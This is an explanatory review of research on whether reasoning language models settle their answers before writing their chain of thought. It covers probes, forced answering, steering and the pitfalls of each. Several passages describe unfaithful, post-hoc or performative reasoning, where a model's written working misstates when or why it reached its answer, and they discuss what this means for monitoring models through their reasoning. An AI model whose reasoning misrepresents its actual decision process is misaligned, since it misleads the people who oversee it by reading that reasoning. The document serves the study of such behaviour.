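# Detecting when a language model has already decided before it starts reasoning

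## What does it mean to decide before reasoning?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working, called the chain of thought or reasoning text, before it answers. The model restates the problem, tries an approach, reconsiders it, and ends on an answer, a refusal or a call to an outside tool such as a search engine. The order of these steps does not show when the model decided, even though the text reads like a record of it deciding. The model may have had its answer when it began to write, or it may have reached the answer a third of the way in and kept writing. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, ask whether such a model decides before or after it thinks.

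Researchers were already studying this question in 2023, before reasoning models, when chat models reasoned in writing mainly because the prompt told them to think step by step. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues added examples to the prompt that nudged a model towards a particular answer. The model gave that answer, but its written reasoning explained it some other way. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues then studied whether reasoning affects the answer when the prompt contains no such nudge. They used the term post-hoc reasoning for reasoning that a model produces after its conclusion is already fixed. They also pointed out that sampling the reasoning before the answer does not mean the reasoning caused the answer.

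### How a reasoning model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The prompt's tokens pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, a vector of typically a few thousand numbers. The model computes this vector from the previous layer's hidden states for that token and the tokens before it. At the top layer, the model uses the last token's hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token. Deterministic (or "greedy") decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The software adds the chosen token to the sequence and runs the model again to produce the next one.

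A reasoning model does this over a longer output with a fixed layout: the prompt, a marker that opens the reasoning, the reasoning text, a marker that closes it, and the answer. Write x for the prompt, r₁ to rₙ for the tokens of the reasoning text and a for the answer. The probability of one complete output is then

p(r, a | x) = p(r₁ | x) × p(r₂ | x, r₁) × … × p(a | x, r₁, …, rₙ)

Each factor depends on everything to its left. The answer can therefore depend on both the reasoning text and the prompt directly, since both are in the model's input when it answers. The formula doesn't determine how much each contributes, so it holds whether the answer depends on every line of the reasoning or on none of it.

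The architecture limits what the model can do without the text. Within one pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that it can return to an early layer only as a token that the model writes and then takes as input. A long series of steps that each depend on the one before must therefore go through the reasoning text at some point. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how many steps a single pass can handle. They trained small transformers (the architecture of nearly all current language models) on a task much like tracking an object's orientation through a list of rotations, with no written working. A model with two layers kept track for about 8 steps, one with four layers for about 30, and one with eight for about 110.

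### Three ways to look for an early answer

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states. They run the model on many prompts, save the hidden state at a chosen place (often the last token before the reasoning starts), and record each run's final answer. The probe learns to predict the answer from the saved state, and the researchers test it on prompts it has not seen. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a simple probe for yes-or-no questions. It is a direction, calculated as the average state of the runs that ended in "yes" minus the average state of those that ended in "no". A new state scores high if it points in that direction. The usual measure of a probe is AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

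Forced answering needs no classifier. The experimenter cuts the reasoning text at some point, adds the usual end-of-reasoning marker and a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and reads the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers. Cutting the text at the very start gives these probabilities before any reasoning.

Steering changes the hidden state, whereas a probe only reads it. The experimenter picks a vector v, often the same difference of averages that serves as a probe, and replaces each hidden state h with h + αv while the model runs. The size of α sets the strength of the push, and its sign sets whether the push is along v or against it. Since a hard enough push in any direction can disrupt a model, Cox and colleagues compare the effect with that of an equally large push in an unrelated direction.

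### Four claims that often run together

"The model had already decided" can mean at least four things, and none of them establishes the one after it.

- The answer is predictable: the prompt alone is enough to tell what the model will say.
- It is readable: a probe can recover it from the hidden state before the reasoning starts.
- It is stable: the model would give the same answer whatever reasoning text followed.
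- The early state is its cause: a change to that state, and to nothing else, would change the answer.

Being able to predict a model's answer is very weak evidence that the model decided before reasoning. Under deterministic decoding, the prompt fixes the first token, the prompt and first token fix the second, and so on, so every answer is a function of the prompt. This is true whether the model had the answer at once or took ten thousand tokens to work it out. A teacher with the answer key can predict a competent pupil's answer to a long division problem, but the pupil still has to do the division. Similarly, the list of rotations in the rotation task completely determines the final orientation, but the two-layer model loses track after about eight rotations.

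The same point undermines an experiment in which someone restarts a deterministic model from many places in its own reasoning text and finds that it gives the same final answer every time. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the answer has to be the same, because from each place the model picks the same next token as before and so reproduces the rest of the text word for word.

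Readability is a stronger condition because the answer, or something closely tied to it, must be present in a state the model has computed. This still doesn't establish that the model has decided. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe may decode an answer the model does not currently prefer, or a preference that later computation will change. Within the reasoning text, the probe may also be picking up the option the model is about to mention, as Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) describe in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*.

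A small study suggests that a model can lean toward one answer and then give another. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked the open model Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. Jo then used a second language model, trained to answer questions about hidden states, to read Qwen3-8B's state just before the recommendation appeared. In five of the six runs that ended in "drive", the reading was "walk". A reading of "walk" therefore did not guarantee that the model would recommend walking, though six runs are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the second model may have misread the state.

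Cox and colleagues distinguish a mild version of stability from a demanding one. In the mild version, the model gives the same answer without its reasoning. In the demanding version, it keeps that answer even when someone replaces its reasoning with an argument for a different answer. A model can pass the first test and fail the second if it doesn't need reasoning to reach its answer but changes that answer when given a misleading argument.

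In a trivial sense, the early state causes everything that comes later. The more interesting claim is that the part of the state that encodes the answer also causes the model to give it. That part could affect the final answer directly, without the reasoning text making any difference. It could also bias the reasoning text, which then produces the answer. In that case the text helps produce the answer, even though the answer was predictable before the reasoning began.

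### A worked example

In a hypothetical experiment, an experimenter gives one model two questions with four options each. The first asks which planet is closest to the sun, and option B is Mercury. The second is a hard chemistry problem. For each question, the experimenter makes the model answer before any reasoning, then samples five separate reasoning texts and reads the answer probabilities at the end of each. The figures are invented, and each cell gives the percentages for A, B, C and D.

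| When the model answers | Planet question | Chemistry question |
|---|---|---|
| Before any reasoning | 2, 95, 2, 1 | 10, 55, 30, 5 |
| After reasoning text 1 | 1, 98, 1, 0 | 1, 97, 2, 0 |
| After reasoning text 2 | 1, 97, 1, 1 | 2, 3, 95, 0 |
| After reasoning text 3 | 0, 99, 1, 0 | 1, 96, 2, 1 |
| After reasoning text 4 | 2, 96, 1, 1 | 92, 5, 2, 1 |
| After reasoning text 5 | 1, 98, 1, 0 | 2, 97, 1, 0 |

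The planet column counts as commitment because B has nearly all the probability at the start and no reasoning text changes that. The chemistry column shows only a lean toward B. B leads before the reasoning and wins three times out of five, but the model ends up highly confident in C after the second text and in A after the fourth. Someone who always guessed B would be right 60% of the time, far above the 25% expected from blind guessing, and might wrongly report that the answer was known in advance.

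All five chemistry runs start from the same prompt, and therefore the same hidden state, and diverge only when sampling first draws a different token. No probe on that opening state can distinguish the run that will end in C from the runs that will end in B, so its accuracy on this question cannot exceed 60%. Shkolnikov (2026) illustrates this with a guessing game in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. A model agrees to pick a secret number and replies only "DONE". When later asked to reveal the number, it may give different numbers in repeated runs, even if every token up to that question was identical. The earlier state therefore cannot have contained the number that a given run later named.

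A third question shows why the first row of the table matters as much as the others. Suppose the problem is a long multiplication. The model gives 25% to each option before reasoning and 98% to D after each of the five texts. It worked out the answer in every run, but anyone who looked only at the ends of the runs would think it had decided from the start, because the final answer never varies. A claim that a model decided before reasoning therefore requires evidence that it strongly favors the same option both before reasoning and at the end.

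Five samples are only enough for an illustration. If the true rate is 60%, the standard error is about 22 percentage points with five samples and about 3.5 with 200. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) drew 200 samples for each alternative they followed at each position in the text, using 100 multiple-choice questions and two 8-billion-parameter models. This took 1.77 billion tokens, which partly explains why so many researchers prefer probes.

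### Settled at the start, or part of the way through

Cox and colleagues use "pre-committed" to describe an answer that the model has determined before it writes any reasoning. Early commitment is a wider category that also includes answers that settle during the reasoning, well before the text ends. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) defines the commitment boundary as the sentence at which a model moves from passing guesses to a stable final answer.

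*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) examines 67,117 characters of reasoning that OLMo-3.1-32B-Think wrote on a geometry problem whose answer is 588. At many points in the text, the researchers sampled 16 continuations and counted how many reached the right answer. Over the first 26% of the text, where the model repeatedly set up a calculation, got it wrong and fixed it, the success rate varied between 0.62 and 1.00. In a long final stretch, every continuation succeeded. The answer was settled long before the model stopped writing, but it was not pre-committed, since the early working could still have gone wrong.

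If a model commits to an answer before it starts reasoning, all of the reasoning is post-hoc, but if it settles on one a quarter of the way in, the first quarter may be the working it appears to be and only the rest is post-hoc. Zhang and colleagues place the settling point at the first moment from which the eventual answer leads by a clear margin and never loses that lead, so it can only be identified after the run is over.

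### Why an early answer need not be a fault

Models often have an answer before they start reasoning because the question only requires recall. A model can name Mercury as the planet nearest the Sun after one pass through its layers, and it would be a worse model if it had to reason to get there. Lanham and colleagues suggested in 2023 that larger models might rely less on their written reasoning because they can already predict the answer with confidence. Cox and colleagues add that when computation is limited, a model gains little from deriving an answer it already has. If it makes a mistake partway through its reasoning, returning to a confident first answer may even be better than continuing from the mistake.

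That argument holds only when the first answer is right. On Jo's car-wash question, the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs, and letting it reason at length corrected very few of them.

A model that names Mercury at once and then gives its reasons is openly reasoning post hoc. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is concerned with a separate problem, performative reasoning, in which the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as though it were undecided. A reader who takes such a text at face value will identify the model's answer correctly but think the model decided later than it did.

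## Can the final answer be read before reasoning starts?

The most direct evidence that a model can hold an answer before it writes any reasoning comes from Cox and colleagues, who trained probes on short yes-or-no questions. They used five open chat models, none of them a reasoning model: Google's Gemma 2 in two sizes (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in three (1.5, 3 and 7 billion). The questions came from four tasks:

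- Anachronisms: does a sentence about the past contain something out of its time, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima?
- Social Chemistry: is an action, such as "keeping things clean", appropriate?
- Sports Understanding: is a sentence such as "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" plausible?
- Logical Deduction: given clues about the order of, say, three books on a shelf, does a statement about them hold?

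For each task they built the probe from 500 questions and tested it on another 500.

### How the probe works

Each prompt contained four worked examples with reasoning, then the question with two options labelled A and B, and ended with "Let's think step by step:". Cox and colleagues saved the hidden state at every layer for that final colon, the last token before the model's own reasoning, and then let the model reason and answer. They shuffled which option was A and sorted the runs by what the answer meant, "yes" or "no", so a model's habit of picking A would not help the probe.

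Write μ_yes and μ_no for the average states, at one layer, over the training questions the model answered "yes" and "no". The probe's direction w and the score of a new state h are

w = μ_yes − μ_no

score(h) = cos(h, w) = (h · w) / (‖h‖ ‖w‖)

The cosine is 1 when h points the same way as w, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose a state had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for "yes" and (1, 2) for "no". Then w is (2, −1). A new state of (4, 1) scores 0.76 and a state of (1, 3) scores −0.14, so the probe ranks the first as more likely to be a "yes".

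AUC depends only on how the scores rank the examples. The method fits only two averages, which is a strength here because a single direction can only pick up information that the model already represents in a simple form. A large neural network trained on hidden states might instead learn to solve the questions itself.

### Results by task

The table gives the range of AUCs across the five models and their average accuracy when they answered at once and when they reasoned first.

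| Task | Probe AUC, lowest to highest | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | 78.4% | 79.6% |
| Social Chemistry | 0.993 to 0.998 | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Sports Understanding | 0.808 to 0.961 | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| Logical Deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | 68.6% | 78.2% |

On Anachronisms and Social Chemistry, probes predict the answer almost perfectly from the state at the colon, and reasoning barely improves accuracy. Probes are weakest on Logical Deduction, where reasoning improves accuracy the most on average. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models compute the answer during the reasoning on this task, so there is less of it to detect beforehand.

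That reading fits the averages for the four tasks better than it fits the details. Reasoning helps about as much on Sports (9 points) as on Logical Deduction (10 points), yet the probes do far better on Sports. Within Logical Deduction, the pattern is reversed. Gemma 2 9B gained most from reasoning, from 65.4% to 89.6%, and had the best probe, at 0.878, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the worst, at 0.688.

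The low AUC for Gemma 2 2B may instead reflect randomness in its answers. The model was right only 62% of the time with or without reasoning, and Cox and colleagues sampled its responses with some randomness. Some of its answers may vary between samples, like those to the invented chemistry problem, which would prevent any early probe from predicting them reliably. A low AUC can therefore mean either that the model worked out the answer in the text or that the answer was partly chance. Sampling each question many times would help distinguish these explanations.

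The reported AUCs are also slightly inflated, because each comes from the layer that scored best on the test questions for that model and task. This hardly matters for an AUC of 0.99, but it could account for a few hundredths of an AUC of 0.69.

### The model's answer or the right answer?

One result suggests that the probe predicts the model's own answer and doesn't just detect the correct one, though the models are usually right on these tasks. After reasoning, Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered only 67.2% of the Anachronisms questions correctly, but the probe still reached 0.988 on its answers. A probe that detected only the correct answer should have scored much lower, because it would have mispredicted many of the answers the model got wrong.

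*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes two probes trained on the same hidden states, one to predict the correct option and the other to predict the option the model chose. The first probe identified the correct option more often than the model did. The second was even more accurate at predicting the model's choice, often exceeding 90%. A model's hidden states can therefore contain both the correct answer and the different answer it is about to give.

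Cox and colleagues think w stands for a general concept, such as implausibility, that settles the answer once it is active for a particular question, rather than for "my answer is yes". To see which words w makes more likely, they passed it through the model's last step, which turns hidden states into word probabilities. For Anachronisms, these words included "impossible". The word lists are noisy, though, and for Gemma 2 2B many of the top entries are fragments with no clear link to the task. Cox and colleagues used steering to test separately whether pushing the hidden states along w also changes the answer.

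### The early answer in reasoning models

Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on one reasoning model, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS 20B. The AUC was again above 0.9 on Anachronisms, but it was considerably lower than for the chat models on the other three tasks. They suggest that reasoning models decide more while writing out their reasoning, because their training rewards reasoning that leads to right answers. This explanation is still a guess, since they tested only one reasoning model.

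Boppana and colleagues used probes on a much larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. On general-knowledge questions with four options, the probes identified the final answer clearly more often than chance while the model was still reading the question. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the answer became readable much more gradually. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues found that probes can also detect early whether a model will call a tool.

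### Forcing a forecast with no reasoning

Yes-or-no probes don't work when the answer could be any name or place. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, used forced answering on such questions. Their model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, predicts news events. A typical question is which stadium will host the second leg of a football tie. The prompt usually includes several retrieved news articles, and the model gives a short answer and an estimated probability that it is right.

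They removed the reasoning by adding an empty thinking block after the prompt, followed by the start of the answer field. They ran each question ten times this way and ten times with normal reasoning, using 302 test questions and two further sets based on Al Jazeera news.

The forced answer matched the most common reasoned answer on 67% of the test questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in the two other sets. Because the answers are open-ended, few would match by chance. The match rate was lowest on the set whose prompts contained no news articles, perhaps because articles often suggest the answer straight away, but the questions in that set also differ.

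The 32B model's match rate was 67%, but some of the other 33% probably reflects random variation between runs rather than a change caused by reasoning. A smaller model from the same family often gave different answers to the same question even when it reasoned every time. Its most common answer to a question accounted for 66% of runs at the least random sampling setting and 30% at the most random. Estimating how many of the 32B model's mismatches are random would require knowing how often two separate batches of reasoned answers match.

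Reasoning barely changed stated confidence. On the test set, the rank correlation between a question's average confidence with and without reasoning was 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical ordering, and confidence did not generally shift up or down. This is weaker evidence of early commitment than the matching answers, because a model can be equally unsure of two different answers. Sarfati and colleagues observe that stated confidence tracks the difficulty of the question and gives little indication of whether reasoning would change the answer.

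Reasoning had a limited effect. On about two-thirds of the test questions, it raised the probability of the answer that was already most likely. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time and settled on the same wrong answer 72% of the time. Overall accuracy rose by 1.9 percentage points. The right answer was usually not among the candidates the model rated likely at the start, so the model failed mostly because it lacked information.

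Sarfati and colleagues also measured how widely the model spread its probability before reasoning. They took its eight most probable answers, rescaled their probabilities p₁ to p₈ to add up to 1, and calculated the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

H is 0 if one answer has all the probability and about 0.69 if two answers share it equally. On the test questions, it ranged from 0 to 2.1. After reasoning, the model was right about 56% of the time on the third of questions with the lowest H, 39% on the middle third and 13% on the highest. A simple classifier based on H and a few related measures selected the questions the model should answer immediately. This saved 30 to 47% of the generated tokens and changed accuracy by no more than about one point on any set, so the early answers to the selected questions were about as good as the reasoned ones.

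Forecasting from a handful of articles favours early answers because it involves picking out and weighing information already in the prompt, and rarely requires a long calculation.

### Reading the hidden state in words

The second language model in Jo's car-wash study is an activation oracle, which, unlike a probe, needs no training on the task. Jo used the six "drive" runs and 16 runs that ended in "walk". He fed the oracle hidden states from Qwen3-8B's middle layer, taken at six places between the start of the response and the recommendation.

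Just before the recommendation, the oracle's reading was "walk" in 15 of the 22 runs. To check whether it was biased toward that word, Jo gave it hidden states from unrelated prompts about philosophy, arithmetic, recipes and code. It answered "walk" only 4 times out of 23, so its default was "drive". It also wasn't just copying nearby words, because it read "walk" from five of the eight short stretches of text Jo fed it that mentioned driving but not walking.

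The results are weaker at the very start of the response, before any reasoning, which is the moment the study's title refers to. There, the reading was "walk" in 6 of the 16 runs that ended in that answer, compared with 4 of 23 for unrelated prompts. Chance could easily produce that gap. The stronger figure comes from a later point, when the model may already have reasoned at length. The readings rose between the two points, but not by enough to rule out noise. Jo's data therefore support the claim that the answer is present before the model states it, but provide little evidence about whether it was present before the reasoning.

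The oracle was also very sensitive to wording. As a check, Jo gave it hidden states that included the written recommendation to walk, where the answer should be easy to find. It got 2 of 16 right when asked "What answer is this model going to give?" and 11 of 16 right when asked "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" about the same hidden states. Someone who tried only the first question might have concluded that the states contained no answer.

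The limit on response length nearly reversed the study's other main finding, that thinking does not cure the mistake. Jo at first allowed 1,024 tokens per response. With thinking switched on, the share of runs that recommended walking ranged from 45 to 95%, depending on the instructions that came before the question, and thinking seemed to help. Jo then read the 35 thinking runs that contained no recommendation and found that the limit had cut off 31 of them before they finished thinking. These had counted as runs without the mistake because they had no answer. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, no run was cut off and the share was 85 to 100%, the same range as with thinking switched off. Thinking did produce nine of the ten correct recommendations, but that was only nine out of 105 thinking runs.

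### Predicting success without knowing the answer

Many probes that look similar predict whether the model's answer will be right, not what it will be. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used nearly the same recipe as Cox and colleagues, but grouped the hidden states by success:

w = μ_correct − μ_incorrect

This direction was built from trivia questions that six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters answered without being told to reason. It predicted whether the models would answer other trivia questions correctly with an AUC of 0.73 to 0.83, and questions about which country a city is in with an AUC of 0.73 to 0.88. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, the AUC fell to between 0.50 and 0.60, which is close to guessing. Replies of "I don't know" clustered at the low end of the scale, so the direction seems to measure something like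 confidence.

A confidence score does not show which answer the model will give. For Mistral 7B, one of the models, the highest-scoring questions included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. These questions have similar scores because the model can answer both, but the scores do not reveal that the answers are 1809 and 1879.

The gap is clearer when models reason. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks to predict whether two chat models would solve maths problems by reasoning step by step. Each set had equal numbers of problems the model solved and failed to solve, so guessing would be 50% accurate. Predictions from the model's hidden state before it wrote its first word were 60 to 76.4% accurate. Predictions from BERT, an older language model that saw only the text of the prompt, were 53.5 to 69.1% accurate.

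The best result, 76.4%, was for Llama 3.1 8B on olympiad problems, and it was no better after the model had finished reasoning. Afzal and colleagues also stopped the model 30% of the way through its text and made it answer immediately. On 100 olympiad problems, only 21 of these answers matched the answer it gave when allowed to finish. The interruption itself changed some answers, since only 57 matched even at 99% of the text. Still, the rise from 21 to 57 suggests that many answers were not settled early on, even though success was already as predictable as it would be at the end.

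A probe can predict success simply by recognising hard problems. Anyone who sees an olympiad problem can guess that a small model will fail, without knowing which wrong number it will write. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, makes this precise by splitting the AUC in two. Take all pairs of one successful and one failed attempt, and let λ be the share of pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. Then

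AUC_pooled = λ × AUC_within + (1 − λ) × AUC_between

where "within" covers pairs from the same problem and "between" pairs from different ones. If each problem has only one attempt, λ is 0 and the AUC measures nothing but how well the probe ranks problems. And for a probe that reads the state before the first token, AUC_within is exactly 0.5, because every attempt at a problem starts from the same state.

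Bulut rebuilt a published probe that predicts success from the first four tokens of a response. Its AUC was 0.849 across all problems, but only 0.496, about chance, at separating good attempts from bad ones at the same problem. A measure of difficulty that used nothing from the attempt itself reached an AUC of 0.873 on 192,000 DeepSeek-R1 responses.

In the forecasting study, Sarfati and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the 8-billion-parameter forecaster would be right. The probes reached an AUC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, which the researchers consider consistent with an early forecast. However, a probe that had only learned which questions are hard would also predict whether the forecaster would be right. The matching forced answers are much better evidence of an early forecast because that test compares the answers themselves.

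A model's success also becomes harder to predict from its opening state when it reasons more. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-OSS 20B on maths problems at three levels of reasoning effort and took the majority answer of five attempts. Accuracy rose from 86.6% at the lowest level to 92.0% at the highest, while the AUC for predicting success with a linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network trained on the same states still reached 0.76 at the highest level, so the states probably still held much of the information in a form that a linear probe misses. The answer probes that Cox and colleagues found to be weak on this model could have missed information for the same reason, since they also used a single direction.

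## Does a readable answer mean a decision has been made?

If a probe can predict a model's answer, something in the hidden state correlates with that answer, but it need not be a decision. The probe may have memorised its training examples, or it may rely on words in the question that hint at the answer. It may also track the correct answer instead of the one the model will give, or just the next word the model will write. Researchers have a test for each of these possibilities, but they have not run most of these tests on the best-known answer probes.

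### Memorised labels and lucky layers

A large enough probe can fit almost any set of labels. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, the control task, in which researchers retrain the same probe on random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the resulting measure:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

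*Cosine Misleads* (2026) applies it to probes that read an answer letter from models that process images and text. The researchers gave each of 191 questions a random letter from A to D and retrained the probes. Selectivity was above 25 percentage points at one place in the models' input and under 10 at another. The lower figure could easily come from the uneven mix of correct answers alone. A is the correct answer to 71 of the 191 questions, so a probe that always picks A scores 37% on the real labels and about 25% on the random ones, a selectivity of 12 points.

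A control task can also detect little memorisation if every test question is new, because no probe can predict a random letter better than chance for a question it has never seen. Memorisation inflates a score when the test data contains near-copies of the training data. That can easily happen when hidden states from the same reasoning text appear in both, because they closely resemble each other. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) avoids this by splitting the data by question, so that no probe is tested on a text it was trained on.

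Han and colleagues show that a probe can memorise its training examples without learning anything that works on new ones. They trained four probes of increasing size, the largest with 6.3 million parameters, to read a model's final answer to a puzzle before the model wrote any reasoning. Accuracy on the training puzzles rose with probe size from 0.30 to 0.96. On new puzzles it stayed between 0.157 and 0.193, about what guessing would give (0.176).

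Boppana and colleagues, like Cox and colleagues, report results from the layer where their probe did best, which can also make the probe look better than it is. With 500 test questions, half "yes" and half "no", the AUC of a probe that guesses at random has a standard error of about 0.026, so the best of 30 independent probes of this kind would score about 0.55. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers are similar. Choosing the layer using only the training data avoids this problem.

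### What the question gives away

The model computes its hidden state from the prompt, so the prompt fully determines the state before reasoning starts. *Before the Choice* (2026) argues that any claim about what a state represents therefore needs a comparison with the input text. The usual comparison is a text-only baseline, a simple classifier that predicts the same thing as the probe using only the words of the prompt. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the probe's success is not evidence that the model has worked anything out.

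Mendi and Bent (2026) ran this comparison on Qwen3-8B in *Why2Speak*. The model read part of a group conversation and decided whether to speak or stay silent. Their baseline, TF-IDF, counts the words in a text and gives more weight to rare ones. Before reasoning, the probe predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.664, against 0.631 for the baseline. That difference is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. After reasoning, the probe reached 0.976.

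The jump shows that the decision became much easier to read during the reasoning, but it may have been just as easy to read in the text itself. The word counts still covered only the conversation, so they would have missed it if the model had written by the end of its reasoning that it should stay silent. Mendi and Bent give a similar warning about another of their probes, which reads the model's reason for speaking.

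They also trained a version of the model to give its decision immediately, without reasoning. A probe at the end of the prompt then reached 0.997, while word counts reached 0.621. This shows how well a probe can read a decision the model has already made, although it is the easiest possible case because the very next token is the decision.

The weak early signal came from short, three-line conversations. On complete conversations, Mendi and Bent found a modest signal beyond the text baseline before reasoning began, so they do not treat the weak result as general. A probe trained on the short conversations also performed near chance on complete ones.

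Word counts are a weak baseline. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests probes that predict, 48 tokens into the reasoning, whether the answer will be right. It compares them with several predictors that use the visible text, including a fine-tuned language model, and the hidden-state probes did not outperform all of them across questions. But a strong text-based predictor may solve the problem itself. A capable language model shown a general-knowledge question will usually choose the right option, so it will usually match DeepSeek-R1's answer without any access to DeepSeek-R1. A tie between a probe and such a predictor would not show whether DeepSeek-R1 had decided. The most useful baseline is one that can pick up hints in the wording but cannot do the task.

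Few of the main probe studies include one:

| Study | What the probe predicts | Classifier that sees only the prompt | Separate score on questions the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox and colleagues | The model's answer | None reported | None reported |
| Boppana and colleagues | The model's answer | None in the main results | None in the main results |
| Afzal and colleagues | Whether the model will succeed | BERT | Does not apply |
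| Mendi and Bent | The model's decision to speak | Word counts | None reported |
| Han and colleagues, on MMLU | The model's answer | None reported | Yes, on 102 questions |

The missing baseline matters most for Cox and colleagues, whose probes are the strongest evidence of an answer before reasoning. In their Anachronisms task, the word "iPhone" is enough to identify a sentence about Iwo Jima as anachronistic, so a classifier that only counts words might do quite well after training on 500 such sentences. Boppana and colleagues compared their probes with a language model that read text, but it read the reasoning so far and could reply that no answer was apparent yet. This comparison measured how much the reasoning had revealed about the answer, not how well the answer could be predicted from the prompt alone.

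The last column of the table shows whether a probe might be tracking the correct answer rather than the model's answer, which can be tested only on questions the model gets wrong. On the 102 MMLU questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, Han and colleagues' probe gave the model's letter 79.8% of the time and the correct letter 11.5% of the time. Cox and colleagues don't report this split, but their near-perfect AUC for a model that was right only two-thirds of the time also suggests that their probe tracks the model's answer. A text-only baseline is still needed, because a word counter trained on a model's answers could also learn its habitual mistakes.

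### The word about to be written

To compare several options in its reasoning, a model has to name them. Just before it writes a name, its hidden state must contain the information needed to produce that name. If the name is also the final answer, a probe for the final answer will succeed at that point, even if the model is only listing options and has not yet chosen one.

Han and colleagues saw this in Qwen3.5-4B on DecisionDepth, a set of artificial puzzles in which the model follows rules to pick one of several candidates. Sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, their probe identified it 18.2% of the time, which is chance. Its accuracy rose to 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after.

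Their method, emission-controlled probing, trains two probes at the same token. It works as follows:

1. Find the first place where the reasoning names a wrong candidate, as long as it has not yet named the right one. Take the token just before that name.
2. Save the hidden state for that token.
3. Train one probe to predict M, the candidate the model is about to name, and another of the same design to predict F, its final answer.
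4. Test both on new puzzles and subtract the score each could get by chance.

Han and colleagues kept only runs that ended in the right answer, 98.7% of 1,040 runs for Qwen3.5-4B. M is therefore always a wrong candidate and F always the right one, so a probe can't predict both correctly by reading a single name. Each candidate appears once in the puzzle, in the same role and in a random position, so the wording gives no hint of the answer.

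Both probes score candidate k as

sₖ = (Ux) · (Vaₖ)

where x is the hidden state, aₖ is a vector that represents the candidate, and the matrices U and V reduce each of them to four numbers. The candidate with the highest score is the prediction. With only 20,480 adjustable numbers, the probe is small by the standards of the field.

The chance levels differ. With K candidates, a guess at F is right 1/K of the time. A probe for M could do slightly better just by learning to avoid the right answer, which would leave K − 1 candidates, so Han and colleagues set its chance level at 1/(K − 1). Averaged over the puzzles, these levels were 0.186 for F and 0.234 for M. The emission gap is the difference between the two probes' scores above chance:

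gap = (accuracy on M − chance for M) − (accuracy on F − chance for F)

For Qwen3.5-4B, on 353 puzzles, this gives

(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) = 0.732 − 0.035 ≈ 0.70

The state almost always predicted which candidate the model was about to mention but barely predicted which one it would choose. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, with accuracies of 0.867 for the next mention and 0.240 for the final choice, and a gap of 0.575. The result does not depend on the last layer, where a model has to predict its next token. In Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy for the next candidate had already reached 0.906 at layer 20 of 32, while accuracy for the final answer stayed near chance at every layer tested.

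A low score for F could also mean that the probe was too weak to find the answer. To check, Han and colleagues planted a signal by adding the right candidate's vector to every hidden state, and then retrained the probe. It identified the answer 97.5% of the time at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth of that strength, and 24.9% at a thirtieth. With no planted signal, the figure was 22.1%. If Qwen3.5-4B represents its answer in the same form as the planted signal, then its own signal was weaker than the weakest one planted. The check cannot rule out that the model uses another form, and it may well do so.

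### A setting where the final answer dominates

Han and colleagues then found the opposite pattern in a reasoning model. They ran Qwen3-8B with thinking switched on, using MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question. Like Boppana and colleagues, they used an attention probe, which combines the hidden states of all the tokens so far. They took M to be the first option letter to appear in the next 64 tokens, and tested every position in the thinking where M differed from the final answer.

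On 467 new questions, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 0.628, and the probe for the next letter beat its baseline by 0.230, about 0.40 less. The final answer was readable even before the text had mentioned any option. Its probe beat the baseline by 0.402 at that stage, so it cannot have been copying a letter from the text.

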